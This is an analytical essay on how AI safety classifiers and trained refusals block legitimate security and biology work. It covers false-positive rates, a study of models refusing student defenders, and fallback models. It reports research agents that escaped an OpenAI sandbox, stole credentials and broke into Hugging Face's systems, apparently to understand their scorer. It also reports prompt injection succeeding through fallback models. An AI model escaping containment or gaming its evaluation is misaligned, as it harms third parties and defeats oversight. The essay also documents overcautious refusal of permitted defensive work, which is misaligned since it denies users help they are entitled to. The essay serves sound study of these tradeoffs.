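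Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5 because the underlying model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, so each harmful request the filter missed could do more damage. Anthropic could instead have held the model back until it had a more precise filter. In biology, where it blocked almost every query at launch, it estimated that waiting would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Releasing the model earlier let people use it sooner for other work, but put most of the burden on people in the two restricted fields.

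### When almost every request is harmless

Suppose a company receives a million requests and 1,000 of them are malicious, a base rate of 0.1%. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. The filter therefore blocks 50,900 requests, of which 950 are malicious and 49,950 are harmless. Under 2% of the blocked requests are malicious, even though the filter classifies 95% of each group correctly.

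The table compares this filter with three others. The wider margin and the looser threshold use the same classifier at different settings, and their error rates are invented. The last row assumes a better classifier.

| Filter | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Wider margin: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 15% | 990 | 149,850 | 0.7% |
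| Looser threshold: catches 80%, wrongly blocks 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Better classifier: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |

If b is the base rate, c the share of malicious requests caught and e the share of harmless requests blocked, the share of blocks that are correct is bc / (bc + (1 − b)e). For half the blocks to be correct in this example, the filter could block only about one harmless request in a thousand.

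The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of requests that are malicious, which outsiders don't know. If it were 1%, the first filter would block 59,000 requests, about 16% of them correctly. The base rate is presumably higher among requests for exploits than among requests for recipes, so a filter that blocks only exploit requests would be correct more often than these averages suggest.

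A filter can be worth having even if 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Suppose a wrong block costs a user $20 in lost time, and each malicious request would have led to $10,000 of damage on average. The first filter prevents $9.5 million of damage and wastes about $1 million of users' time. The wider margin is harder to justify. It catches 40 more malicious requests, which prevents $400,000 of damage, but it also blocks another 99,900 harmless ones, which costs users almost $2 million. It would pay for itself only if each extra malicious request caught would have done about $50,000 of damage on average.

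Anthropic's case for the wide margin rests on the claim that the damage from Fable 5 could be that large or larger. This is plausible for abilities that no other model has, but much weaker for abilities that open-weight models already have. The calculation also adds together losses to different people, since the company suffers when its model helps an attack, but its users lose the $20.

Users can shift some of that burden back to the developer by leaving. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A large customer's complaint probably counts for more than a volunteer maintainer's.

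### Errors over a long session

AI models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. An agent repairing a clinic's booking software might take 60 steps in a session, such as reading files, running tests and editing code. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps and the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 45% of harmless sessions of that length, because the chance of completing all 60 steps without a block is 0.99^60, or about 55%.

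| Wrong blocks per step | Harmless 60-step sessions interrupted |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 6% |

Real errors cluster within sessions because an agent keeps earlier files and messages in its working memory. One suspicious file can trigger the classifier repeatedly, while a session without such a file runs uninterrupted. Fewer sessions therefore fail than the table suggests, but the failures fall mostly on people whose work involves exploit code.

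Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran into this problem in April 2026. PiunikaWeb reported that once the filter had flagged something in a conversation as a violation, it could reject even a simple follow-up message, and researchers had to start over. A person can see what happened and open a new session, but an unattended agent may stop halfway through a repair.

### Refusals at a student competition

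The most detailed study of AI models wrongly refusing security requests is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 2,390 single-question conversations from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from people with permission to do the work, so every refusal denied help to a legitimate user.

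The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. They searched the replies for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm unable to", and counted 291 refusals, or 12.2% of the conversations. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The study measured only the models' own refusals, not blocks by a separate classifier.

Refusals were most common in some of the work that matters most to a defender:

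| Kind of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the others. But the words alone were a poor guide to which requests a model would refuse. Campbell and colleagues trained a predictor on each request's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its overall meaning. Given one refused request and one answered request, it identified the refused one about 83% of the time. A predictor that used only the attack words and any claims of permission was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models seem to have refused requests whose general subject was close to hacking, whether or not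 a particular word appeared.

The models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests with phrases such as "authorized" or "blue team", the usual name for defenders, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When such a request also contained an attack word, they refused 50% of the time. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate these claims with attackers, who often pretend to have permission.

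The evidence for that explanation is thin, though the explanation makes sense. Based on the overall averages, only about 6% of the requests contained a claim of permission, and students may have added one mainly when asking for something risky. To test this, the researchers rewrote requests to remove the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they describe rewriting the requests that the models had refused, and a model that varies its answers would accept some of those on a second try anyway. In their printed example, a student wants a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network. The rewritten version replaces "competition try-out" with "challenge", so it still gives the model an innocent reason.

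The search for set phrases also overcounted refusals. It counted any reply containing "could be used for" as a refusal, even if the model went on to answer in full. Three of the researchers read 200 replies and judged 35% to be refusals, while the search flagged 50%. If the search overcounted by the same proportion throughout, the true overall rate would be about 8.5%. This correction is rough because the sample had a higher share of refusals than the full set. The researchers also do not report how many requests there were for each kind of work, so the striking figure for system hardening may be based on a small number of requests.

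The models date from 2024, and the companies have since replaced them and most of their safeguards. The study is still good evidence that a model can refuse a substantial share of permitted defensive work, but it doesn't show how often defenders are refused or blocked in December 2026.

### What newer figures measure

When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic said that under 5% of all sessions involved a fallback, in which a weaker model answers instead. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is a ceiling on the disruption rather than a false-positive rate. The figure is also an average across all users. If security work made up 3% of sessions, the filter could interrupt every one of those sessions and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

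Outside tests suggest that the burden was very uneven. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes results from two testing firms. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back in about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Some of those questions may have asked for things that Anthropic meant to block, so the Vals AI figure isn't a false-positive rate either.

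Individual researchers described restrictions that no policy called for. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, said the model refused even to read a blog post, SC Media reported. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, although secure coding is on Anthropic's list of benign uses.

Anthropic has since reported large improvements. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, states that the new safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, even though the company had chosen a wider margin because the model was more capable. The new safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Axios reported that some users could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with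 stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a further drop of about 60% in cyber blocks with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic described as just as well protected.

These two figures probably don't measure the same thing, since one concerns certain users' sessions and the other comes from early tests across several products. If they did, 100 interventions on Fable 5 would have become 16 on Fable 5.2. Part of the September drop also came from a rule change that lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, a task Fable 5 often blocked. That helps defenders, but it doesn't mean the classifier had become better at telling them from attackers.

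Anthropic also uses the term "false positive" more narrowly in its reports than the people affected do, counting only blocked uses that it did not intend to block. If the classifier stops a bug bounty hunter from writing an exploit that a software maker has asked for, Anthropic does not count the block because the classifier is working as designed. A company could therefore truthfully report that its false positives had almost disappeared while it still blocked honest penetration testers as much as before.

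A performance test gives rare evidence of how cyber safeguards affect work outside security. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks for AI agents, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards, although the tasks are in fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for part of the difference. Anthropic ran the test with earlier, less precise safeguards, so the gap may since have narrowed.

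Each layer of protection adds its own wrong refusals. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several defences on the same 100 harmless requests, which were not specifically about security. The unprotected model refused 8% of them. With a guard model, a separate AI system that screens the traffic, 26% went unanswered. An instruction urging the model to be careful raised the figure to 39% solely by making the model itself refuse more often. A company that looks only at what its classifier blocks would miss the layer that caused the most wrong refusals in this test.

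### Filters and trained refusals

OpenAI's August 2026 test of advanced security requests helps separate these layers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with the outer filters on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

For this kind of work, the model itself refuses nearly everything, so adjusting the filter's threshold would not help. A vetted user who keeps getting refusals may still assume that the company has not switched the filter off.

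A filter can support tiered access because a company can adjust it for one account at a time. The company can give an unknown user a strict threshold and a verified user a loose one, and reverse either setting within minutes. A refusal trained into the model applies to every user unless the company has also taught the model to take a user's tier into account. Without that training, the company needs a second model for vetted users, which it must train, test and secure.

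A model may also refuse a task it is able to do. OpenAI tested both models on ExploitBench, in which an agent must turn a flaw in the engine that runs code in Chrome into a full exploit. In the standard version of the test, Sol with Blue access did better than the specially trained model. So Sol can do advanced exploit work and will do it in some settings, presumably because the task and its surroundings look like an authorised test.

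The completion rates cover only hard cases, and OpenAI published no equivalent figures for ordinary defensive work such as reviewing code or analysing malware. The outer filters may matter a great deal for these tasks, since OpenAI says they can block legitimate defensive work. The completion rates also measure how often a model is willing to answer, not how well it answers. On a separate test of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below Sol, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed.

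The 95% also has a downside. Someone who steals an account with access to GPT-5.6-Cyber will meet very little resistance from the model, so OpenAI has to rely on login security and monitoring to stop them.

### Why banks report too much

Banks have run automatic filters on their customers' payments for decades, and most of the alerts never lead to a report. The Bank Policy Institute (2018), a trade group for large US banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or roughly one report for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, investigators followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, fewer than two alerts in a thousand led to a follow-up.

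The trade group wants lighter rules, and its measure doesn't count every use of a report. Investigators search the government's database of reports for years without telling the bank, so a report that nobody followed up at the time may still help solve a case. But even with a generous allowance for such cases, most alerts would still be about honest customers.

Heavy penalties for failing to report can make reports less useful. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) presents an economic model of a bank that monitors payments and an agency that investigates the bank's reports. The bank knows more than the agency about how suspicious each payment is. The agency fines the bank for failing to report a payment that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one.

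Suppose it costs the bank $100 to file a report and the fine for missing a launderer is $10,000. The bank saves money by reporting any payment with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $1 million, it should report anything with more than a 0.01% chance, which might be nearly every payment. The agency can't investigate them all, and it can no longer tell which ones the bank found suspicious. If the bank reports every payment, the agency gets no more information than if the bank reported none.

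Takáts found that US data fitted this pattern. As fines increased, banks filed more reports, but money-laundering prosecutions fell. The data support the model but don't prove it, because prosecutors' priorities may also have changed over those years. He proposed lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report to discourage weak ones.

An AI company's filter can produce the same flood. Spending five minutes on each of the 50,900 blocks in the earlier example would take staff more than 4,200 hours, or about two years for one person. At a 1% error rate, it would take about 900 hours. Reviewers who see 50 honest users for every attacker are also likely to start clearing cases without reading them closely.

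Penalties may already have pushed one filter in this direction. After the US government's export controls forced Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the Amazon bypass but also stopped harmless coding more often. A bank in Takáts's model responds to a heavy fine in the same way, but one case can't show that companies generally do.

The company could create an internal version of Takáts's fee by giving the team that runs the filter a limit on wrong blocks as well as a target for attacks caught. The team would then have to give up its least useful blocks. The case for doing this is stronger than it was for banks, because a mistaken block interrupts someone's work at once, while a customer may never notice a mistaken report to the Treasury.

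### Flagged accounts and weaker models

OpenAI and Anthropic also judge requests partly by the account's history. Throttling, which restricts an account after repeated suspicious requests, can catch an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking parts. But it compounds the filter's errors if the company simply counts blocked requests.

Suppose a thief sends 20 malicious requests in a month to a model whose filter blocks 95% of them, or 19. A penetration tester sends 400 legitimate requests, and the filter wrongly blocks 15% of them, or 60, because so much of her work falls in the safety margin. A rule that restricts accounts after 50 blocks would restrict only her account.

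The thief can manipulate the share of requests blocked, although this measure seems fairer because his share is 95% and the tester's is 15%. If he adds 380 requests about ordinary programming and the filter wrongly blocks 5% of those, he will have 38 blocks out of 400, or 9.5%, and look safer than the tester. If the company then lowers the threshold for her account, she will collect still more blocks and look even more suspicious. A human reviewer could break this cycle by reading what she was doing.

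Rerouting is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, though from a weaker model, but it has been triggered by mistake. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling scientist at the Gates Foundation. In Claude Code, the classifier switched him to Opus 4.8 at the start of almost every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". He said no files or other material were present. Because the switch recurred across sessions, the wording of his requests can't have caused it, but his report doesn't establish what did.

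Famulare called the switch silent, and a user who doesn't know that a weaker model has answered can't report the mistake. Anthropic at first went further with requests about building advanced AI models, for which Fable 5 gave weakened help without telling the user. After researchers objected, the company made that safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, these requests now go to an Opus model, as blocked cyber requests do. Hidden weakening makes it harder for an attacker to learn what triggers the filter, but an honest user may trust a poor answer, which in security work could leave a flaw in place.

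Sending suspicious requests to an older model can create a new risk. Anthropic tested whether attackers could take control of Fable 5.1 by hiding instructions in material it read. In one coding test, paddo reports, the system passed 64% of requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack came through the fallback's answers. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

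Paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the system's weakest point. The comparison is somewhat biased against the older model, because the classifier sent it the requests that looked most dangerous and Fable handled the rest. But Anthropic acknowledges that its fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. For those requests, no filter would have been safer than rerouting. A company can find such cases by running the same blocked requests through both models before it chooses a fallback.

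### Blocking fewer honest users

Careful retraining reduced fallbacks from Anthropic's biology filter by about 85% in the company's tests. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing permitted uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data built from those rules and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Cyber filters may be harder to improve this way because a defender's request for an exploit can be identical to an attacker's, whereas a question about a blood test looks quite different from one about making a virus more dangerous.

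A second check can release many of the harmless requests that the first one blocks. Suppose a slower, more careful classifier reviews the 50,900 blocks in the original example, upholding 95% of the correct ones and releasing 90% of the mistaken ones. About 900 malicious and 5,000 harmless requests then remain blocked, so 15% of the blocks are correct instead of under 2%, but the system catches 90% of malicious requests instead of 95%. The gain would be smaller if both classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, and the second check would cost money and make users wait.

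The company can limit how much work an agent loses when the classifier wrongly flags something. It could stop only the step that triggered the classifier, tell the agent which file caused the problem and let it continue with the rest of the job. It could also remove the flagged material from the conversation, so that one file of exploit code doesn't cause later requests to be blocked. Naming the file would give an attacker some information about what triggers the classifier, but a legitimate user could finish the session. Staff can find the classifier's most common mistakes by reading a random sample of blocked requests.

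Verified status can make the same filter more accurate because it changes the odds that a request is malicious. Suppose 80% of honest security workers pass a company's vetting and 4% of malicious applicants do, so an honest applicant is 20 times as likely to pass. In the first example, a blocked request had about a 1 in 54 chance of being malicious. If the same request comes from a verified user, and the mix of applicants matches the mix of requests, that chance falls to about 1 in 1,050.

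Whether to block that request depends on the harm it could do. With the earlier costs of $20 for a wrong block and $10,000 for a missed attack, blocking makes sense when the chance of malice is above about 1 in 500, so the filter should stop the unknown user and let the verified one through. If the request concerned a power station and a missed attack would cost $50,000, blocking would make sense above about 1 in 2,500, and the filter should stop both users. Verification justifies raising the filter's threshold by a limited amount, and a company that switches the filter off for every verified user is giving verification too much weight.

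The system has to get a user's status from the company's own records. The competition study found that students who typed a claim of permission got more refusals, and a model that accepted such claims without proof would be easy to fool. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A signal that the company attaches to the account, outside the text users can write, would help honest users without giving attackers a claim they could type to get the same treatment. Developers could also train the model itself to respond to that signal, which would deal with the refusals that remain when the filter is off.

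Evidence about the task can do the same for people who have no professional record. Once the clinic administrator has proved that she controls her server, she could get a looser filter for tests of that server only. A thief who takes over a verified account, by contrast, gets its looser threshold for every target. The company can guard against this by giving verified status less weight when requests from the account stop resembling its owner's earlier ones, for example when a maintainer who has spent months repairing one library suddenly asks for exploits against a hospital's network.

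## Measuring the harm to defenders

Losses from wrong blocks vary widely. A programmer might lose a minute rewording a question, while a company trying to find an intruder in its network might lose hours when delay is most harmful. Counting every wrong block as a $20 loss simplifies the arithmetic but ignores these differences. Measuring the harm requires finding out what each person did after the block.

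### Four kinds of harm

A defender whose request is blocked may give up the task, finish it late or use another tool. Others never send a request, because they doubt they would qualify for access or they object to the checks.

| Harm | What to count | Who can count it |
|---|---|---|
| Work stopped | Tasks that nobody finished with any tool | The defender |
| Work delayed | Time from the first block to the finished task | The AI company, if the user stays with its model; otherwise the defender |
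| Work moved | Extra cost of the other tool, and any drop in quality | The defender, or a tester who runs the same tasks on both tools |
| People who never apply | Eligible people outside the programme, and their reasons | A surveyor who starts from a list of defenders, not of applicants |

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 legitimate tasks in a month. In 600 cases, the user rewords the request and succeeds after ten minutes, which wastes 100 hours. In 300 cases, the user switches to another company's model and loses two hours, which wastes another 600 hours. Users abandon the remaining 100 tasks. The AI company can see from its records that users succeeded in 600 cases and left in 400, but it can't estimate how many of the 400 tasks were abandoned unless it asks a sample of those users.

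People would have abandoned some of the 100 tasks anyway. If they also abandon 5% of similar tasks that no filter interrupts, the filter caused only about 50 of the 100 losses.

A surveyor could use CVE credits or the membership lists of bug bounty platforms to find some of the people who never apply for access. The survey of US charities used a similar sampling method, so its results are more informative than a count of complaints would be. A sample of credited researchers would still miss beginners and people who work only in secret programmes.

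The student competition study counted refusals of individual questions and did not track what the students did next, so it measured none of these four harms.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

One well-documented case of a gate hindering defensive work began with a test at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the classifiers that normally stop such work to see the models' full ability. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could install software packages only through an internal server.

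According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents found an unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet. They suspected that the models and datasets on Hugging Face might include material related to their test. They found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset, and on 11 July one agent uploaded a file that made Hugging Face's system expose its own secrets. By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets there and had copied four private code repositories.

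Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that scored them. It also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and coordinated through an improvised message board.

#### The blocked investigation

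Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, caught the intrusion. The company then had to reconstruct the agents' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Rob T. Lee, co-author of a post-mortem of the break-in, wrote for SANS, a security training institute, that the agents had scattered code from their test around the system. Responders could not tell this code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder, so they rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean copies.

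The team first gave the log to leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, which the providers' guardrails blocked. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable and reports that they largely refused. Because one source describes blocks and the other refusals, it is unclear whether a classifier or the model itself stopped the work. Approval for looser filters would have helped only if a classifier was responsible.

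Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished an analysis in hours instead of the usual days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a later summary in which the company credits GLM-5.2 with helping it decipher most of the agents' encrypted commands. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

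In the list of categories it published that month, Anthropic counts reading logs and taking malware apart as benign. Blocks on this work were therefore false positives even by the company's narrow definition, unless it regards them as part of the safety margin. The competition study found no refusals for log analysis, but a student's question about a log probably contained far less attack code than Hugging Face's did. The evidence Hugging Face submitted could itself have triggered Anthropic's classifiers.

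In this case, the blocks mainly caused Hugging Face to move work to another tool, with some delay. The length of the delay is uncertain because the company's disclosure gives the time it saved by using AI but not the time it lost to the blocks. Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty* that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face did not claim this. The company linked the blocks to its log analysis and separately described closing the flaw and removing the intruder, so there is no good evidence that the blocks let the agents stay longer.

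Hugging Face pointed out that guardrails had stopped its investigators while no usage policy bound the attacker, but OpenAI itself had removed the attacker's restrictions. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the incident is also evidence for keeping such safeguards. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and that it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned.

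#### What the companies changed

On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its own test. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic have since included incident response in their lowest vetted tiers, and Anthropic's newer classifiers block less cyber work overall.

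These changes help teams that have already applied, but a log like Hugging Face's could still set off a filter or a trained refusal. An AI company could check for this by running every new model and classifier on a set of real incident logs, with the passwords removed, before release. The share of logs that a model analysed completely would be more useful to incident responders than an average block rate across all users.

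### What security workers report

Bianco, who writes for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, calls the time that defenders lose to guardrails the "safety penalty". When a model refuses a request, the analyst has to do the work by hand. Bianco thinks this used to be a fair trade, because hosted models were far better than anything a defender could download. Open-weight models have since closed most of that gap in reasoning, so he argues that defenders now get less in return for putting up with the restrictions.

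TechTarget describes an exercise in which staff at ExtraHop, a threat-detection vendor, asked AI agents to investigate whether attackers were exploiting a known Windows flaw. Many models refused. Most eventually completed a version of the task, but one major model refused every time. The harm in this case was mostly delay, and the firm's experts knew enough to keep trying.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, raised another problem in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He worried that a company under attack could have its account flagged for sending malicious code to a model. A flag could bring stricter treatment after the emergency, which would turn one false positive into many.

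Not everyone thinks the friction is a serious problem. An IBM article reports that Jeff Crume, a senior engineer there, regards safeguards that may slow a model down as just part of the job.

Most of these witnesses have a commercial interest in the issue. Delangue's business depends on open models, and Cisco and ExtraHop sell security products. Their accounts are still good evidence that models refuse legitimate work, and they explain how it happens. But like the complaints about identity checks, they can't establish how often.

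Security teams could produce better evidence by following Bianco's advice to track how often their models refuse. A team could record each request, whether it got a useful answer, how many minutes it lost and what it did instead. If 12 of 400 requests failed, the true failure rate would probably be between about 2% and 5%, though the range would be wider if the failures came in clusters. Twenty teams using the same form could compare results across models and kinds of work.

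The industry's remedy may make blocked tasks harder to count. TechTarget reports that 15 vendors formed the Agentic SOC Alliance in July. The alliance proposes a design that lets security software switch models easily when one blocks a task. The customer may never notice the block, although the vendor pays for the extra models and presumably recovers the cost in its prices.

Download figures are a poor measure of the harm to defenders. *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (SecureWorld, 2026) cites the security vendor ThreatDown, which counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their makers label as free of guardrails. These models were downloaded 22 million times in 30 days. That total doesn't show how many of the users were defenders, and it can include repeated downloads of the same model by one automated system.

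### Who bears the cost

Hugging Face was unusually well placed to find a substitute because its business is running open-weight models. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). At one byte each, they take up about 753 gigabytes of memory. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces that to about 377 gigabytes, still more than ten times the memory of a good laptop.

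*Self-Hosting AI Models*, a guide by the software agency Infinum, puts the monthly cost of running a model at $400 for 7 billion parameters and up to $30,000 for more than 100 billion. A defender could rent the hardware for only a few days, but someone has to know how to set it up.

A reader who commented on Hugging Face's disclosure asked what "the little guys and gals" should do, and whether a model with 27 billion parameters would be good enough. Another replied that four Sparks, small desktop machines from Nvidia, could run GLM-5.2. Together they have 512 gigabytes of memory, which is enough, although they would be much slower than a large server. Neither commenter knew how well the 27-billion-parameter model would have handled the log, but testing it on the same log would show this.

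| | Large firm | Lone researcher | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to hosted models | Can arrange approval in advance through a contract | Can apply for the lowest tier | Can apply, but may have nobody to do it |
| Substitute | A large open-weight model on its own hardware | The same model, rented from a host | An outside response firm or a managed service |
| Most likely harm | Hours of delay | Extra cost and a weaker tool for the hardest work | Work stopped, or a larger bill |

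A lone researcher doesn't need her own server, because she can use a model on a rented host, as the engineer who objected to Anthropic's passport check did. But she then has to send her client's code to the host, and loses the privacy that Hugging Face gained. She is also at a disadvantage on tasks that only the newest closed models can do.

The clinic administrator is probably the worst off. If she pastes a suspicious log into a chat and the filter blocks it, she may not know that another model would analyze it. She could hire a response firm, but if that firm lacks the separate approval that Anthropic requires for client work, the clinic pays for slower work without learning why. Nobody interviews her, so industry testimony is likely to understate this harm.

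#### Size, sector and country

The membership totals Google and Anthropic have announced are little help in judging which defenders are left out. A useful breakdown would give applications, approvals and waiting times by country, organization size and sector, and compare them with the number of defenders in each group.

Approval rates alone could hide most of the difference in access between large and small firms. Suppose an AI company approves 80% of applicants from each group, but 30% of large firms apply and only 1% of small ones do. Then 24% of large firms and 0.8% of small ones have access, a thirtyfold gap.

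The sector matters because the same delay can do far more harm in some sectors than in others. A software firm that loses a day may ship a product late, while a hospital that loses a day during an attack may have to send patients elsewhere. A survey that counted only lost hours would miss this difference.

A defender's country can affect access even after vetting. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, noted that the June export controls applied even to some of Anthropic's employees. His main objection, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, was that no rules described how the government could switch off such a model. A European hospital that relied on the model for its defence could not plan for a shutdown.

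A US ban on Chinese models could deprive American defenders of a substitute for American ones. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that such a ban would have kept GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face when the American models had already failed it. He accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors, but he wants policymakers to test which models are useful to defenders before restricting any.

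### Substitutes and fast approvals

The harm may be small if defenders can switch models easily or get approval quickly. Hugging Face switched and finished its analysis. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, and a forensics article from SANS describes them as highly capable and useful in many investigations. Even Fasano and colleagues, in Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, accept that the model can help people secure their systems. Approval can also be quick, given Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access.

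This is a good argument when the work is routine. A team that reviews old malware can wait two days, and reading a log doesn't require the newest model's skill at building exploits. Some defenders would choose a local model even if hosted ones never blocked anything, because they don't want to send stolen passwords to another company. Counting every switch to an open-weight model as harm would therefore exaggerate the gate's effect.

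David Sacks, who formerly advised the Trump administration on AI, drew the opposite conclusion from the argument about substitutes. Forlini quotes him as saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle easily. He has a point about log analysis, since the restriction kept nothing from attackers. But his argument doesn't apply to tasks that open-weight models still fail.

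The argument that approval is fast is much weaker in an emergency. The summary Schneier reproduces covers about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. The agents got into Hugging Face's production system on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was on Monday 13 July. If the company had noticed at once and applied for access, a two-day wait would have lasted until the attack was ending, and at the average rate the agents would have taken more than 7,500 further actions in that time.

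Attackers can also cause blocks on purpose by planting material that trips a model's safety filters, so the model won't process the evidence. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group, now lists this technique in its catalogue of real attacks. A block rate measured during quiet weeks may therefore understate how often defenders are blocked during an attack.

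Defenders can avoid the wait by preparing a model in advance. Lee wrote for SANS, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide from Hugging Face's staff, urges every enterprise security team to set up an open-weight model before it needs one. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, gave SecureWorld similar advice and said that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. OpenAI and Anthropic had vetting programmes by then, but responders had to apply and wait.

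Having a model ready before an attack makes sense for a large firm but may not for a clinic. Suppose a platform has a 50% chance of a serious break-in each year, and having a model ready would save it $500,000 if one happened. Preparation is then worth up to $250,000 a year. For a clinic with a 2% chance of a break-in and a potential saving of $20,000, it is worth only $400 a year, which wouldn't pay for many hours of a technician's time. Thousands of clinics could reasonably decide not to prepare, and some of them would then be attacked. An emergency route to access, built into the appeals process, would help them most because they would use it only when they needed it.

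### Flaws that nobody found

The largest harm could be vulnerabilities that stayed in software because access restrictions stopped the researchers who would have found them. No one knows how many there are. The vulnerabilities Glasswing members found show what some vetted users achieved, but not what excluded researchers would have added. An attacker may be the first to find a missed flaw, or another researcher may find it a month later, in which case the restrictions caused a delay.

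Some evidence suggests that excluded researchers would have found different flaws. TechTarget reports that when Palo Alto Networks tested AI models in complex environments, no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. A researcher who loses access to one model may therefore miss flaws even if her substitute is equally good on average. Palo Alto Networks sells a service built on this research, so an independent test would help.

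Small overlaps also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one search of a program finds 40 flaws, a second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second search found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If its 30 flaws are also 30% of the total, the program has about 100. The two searches found 58 different flaws, which leaves about 42. The real number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the easy flaws and so overlap more than chance would predict.

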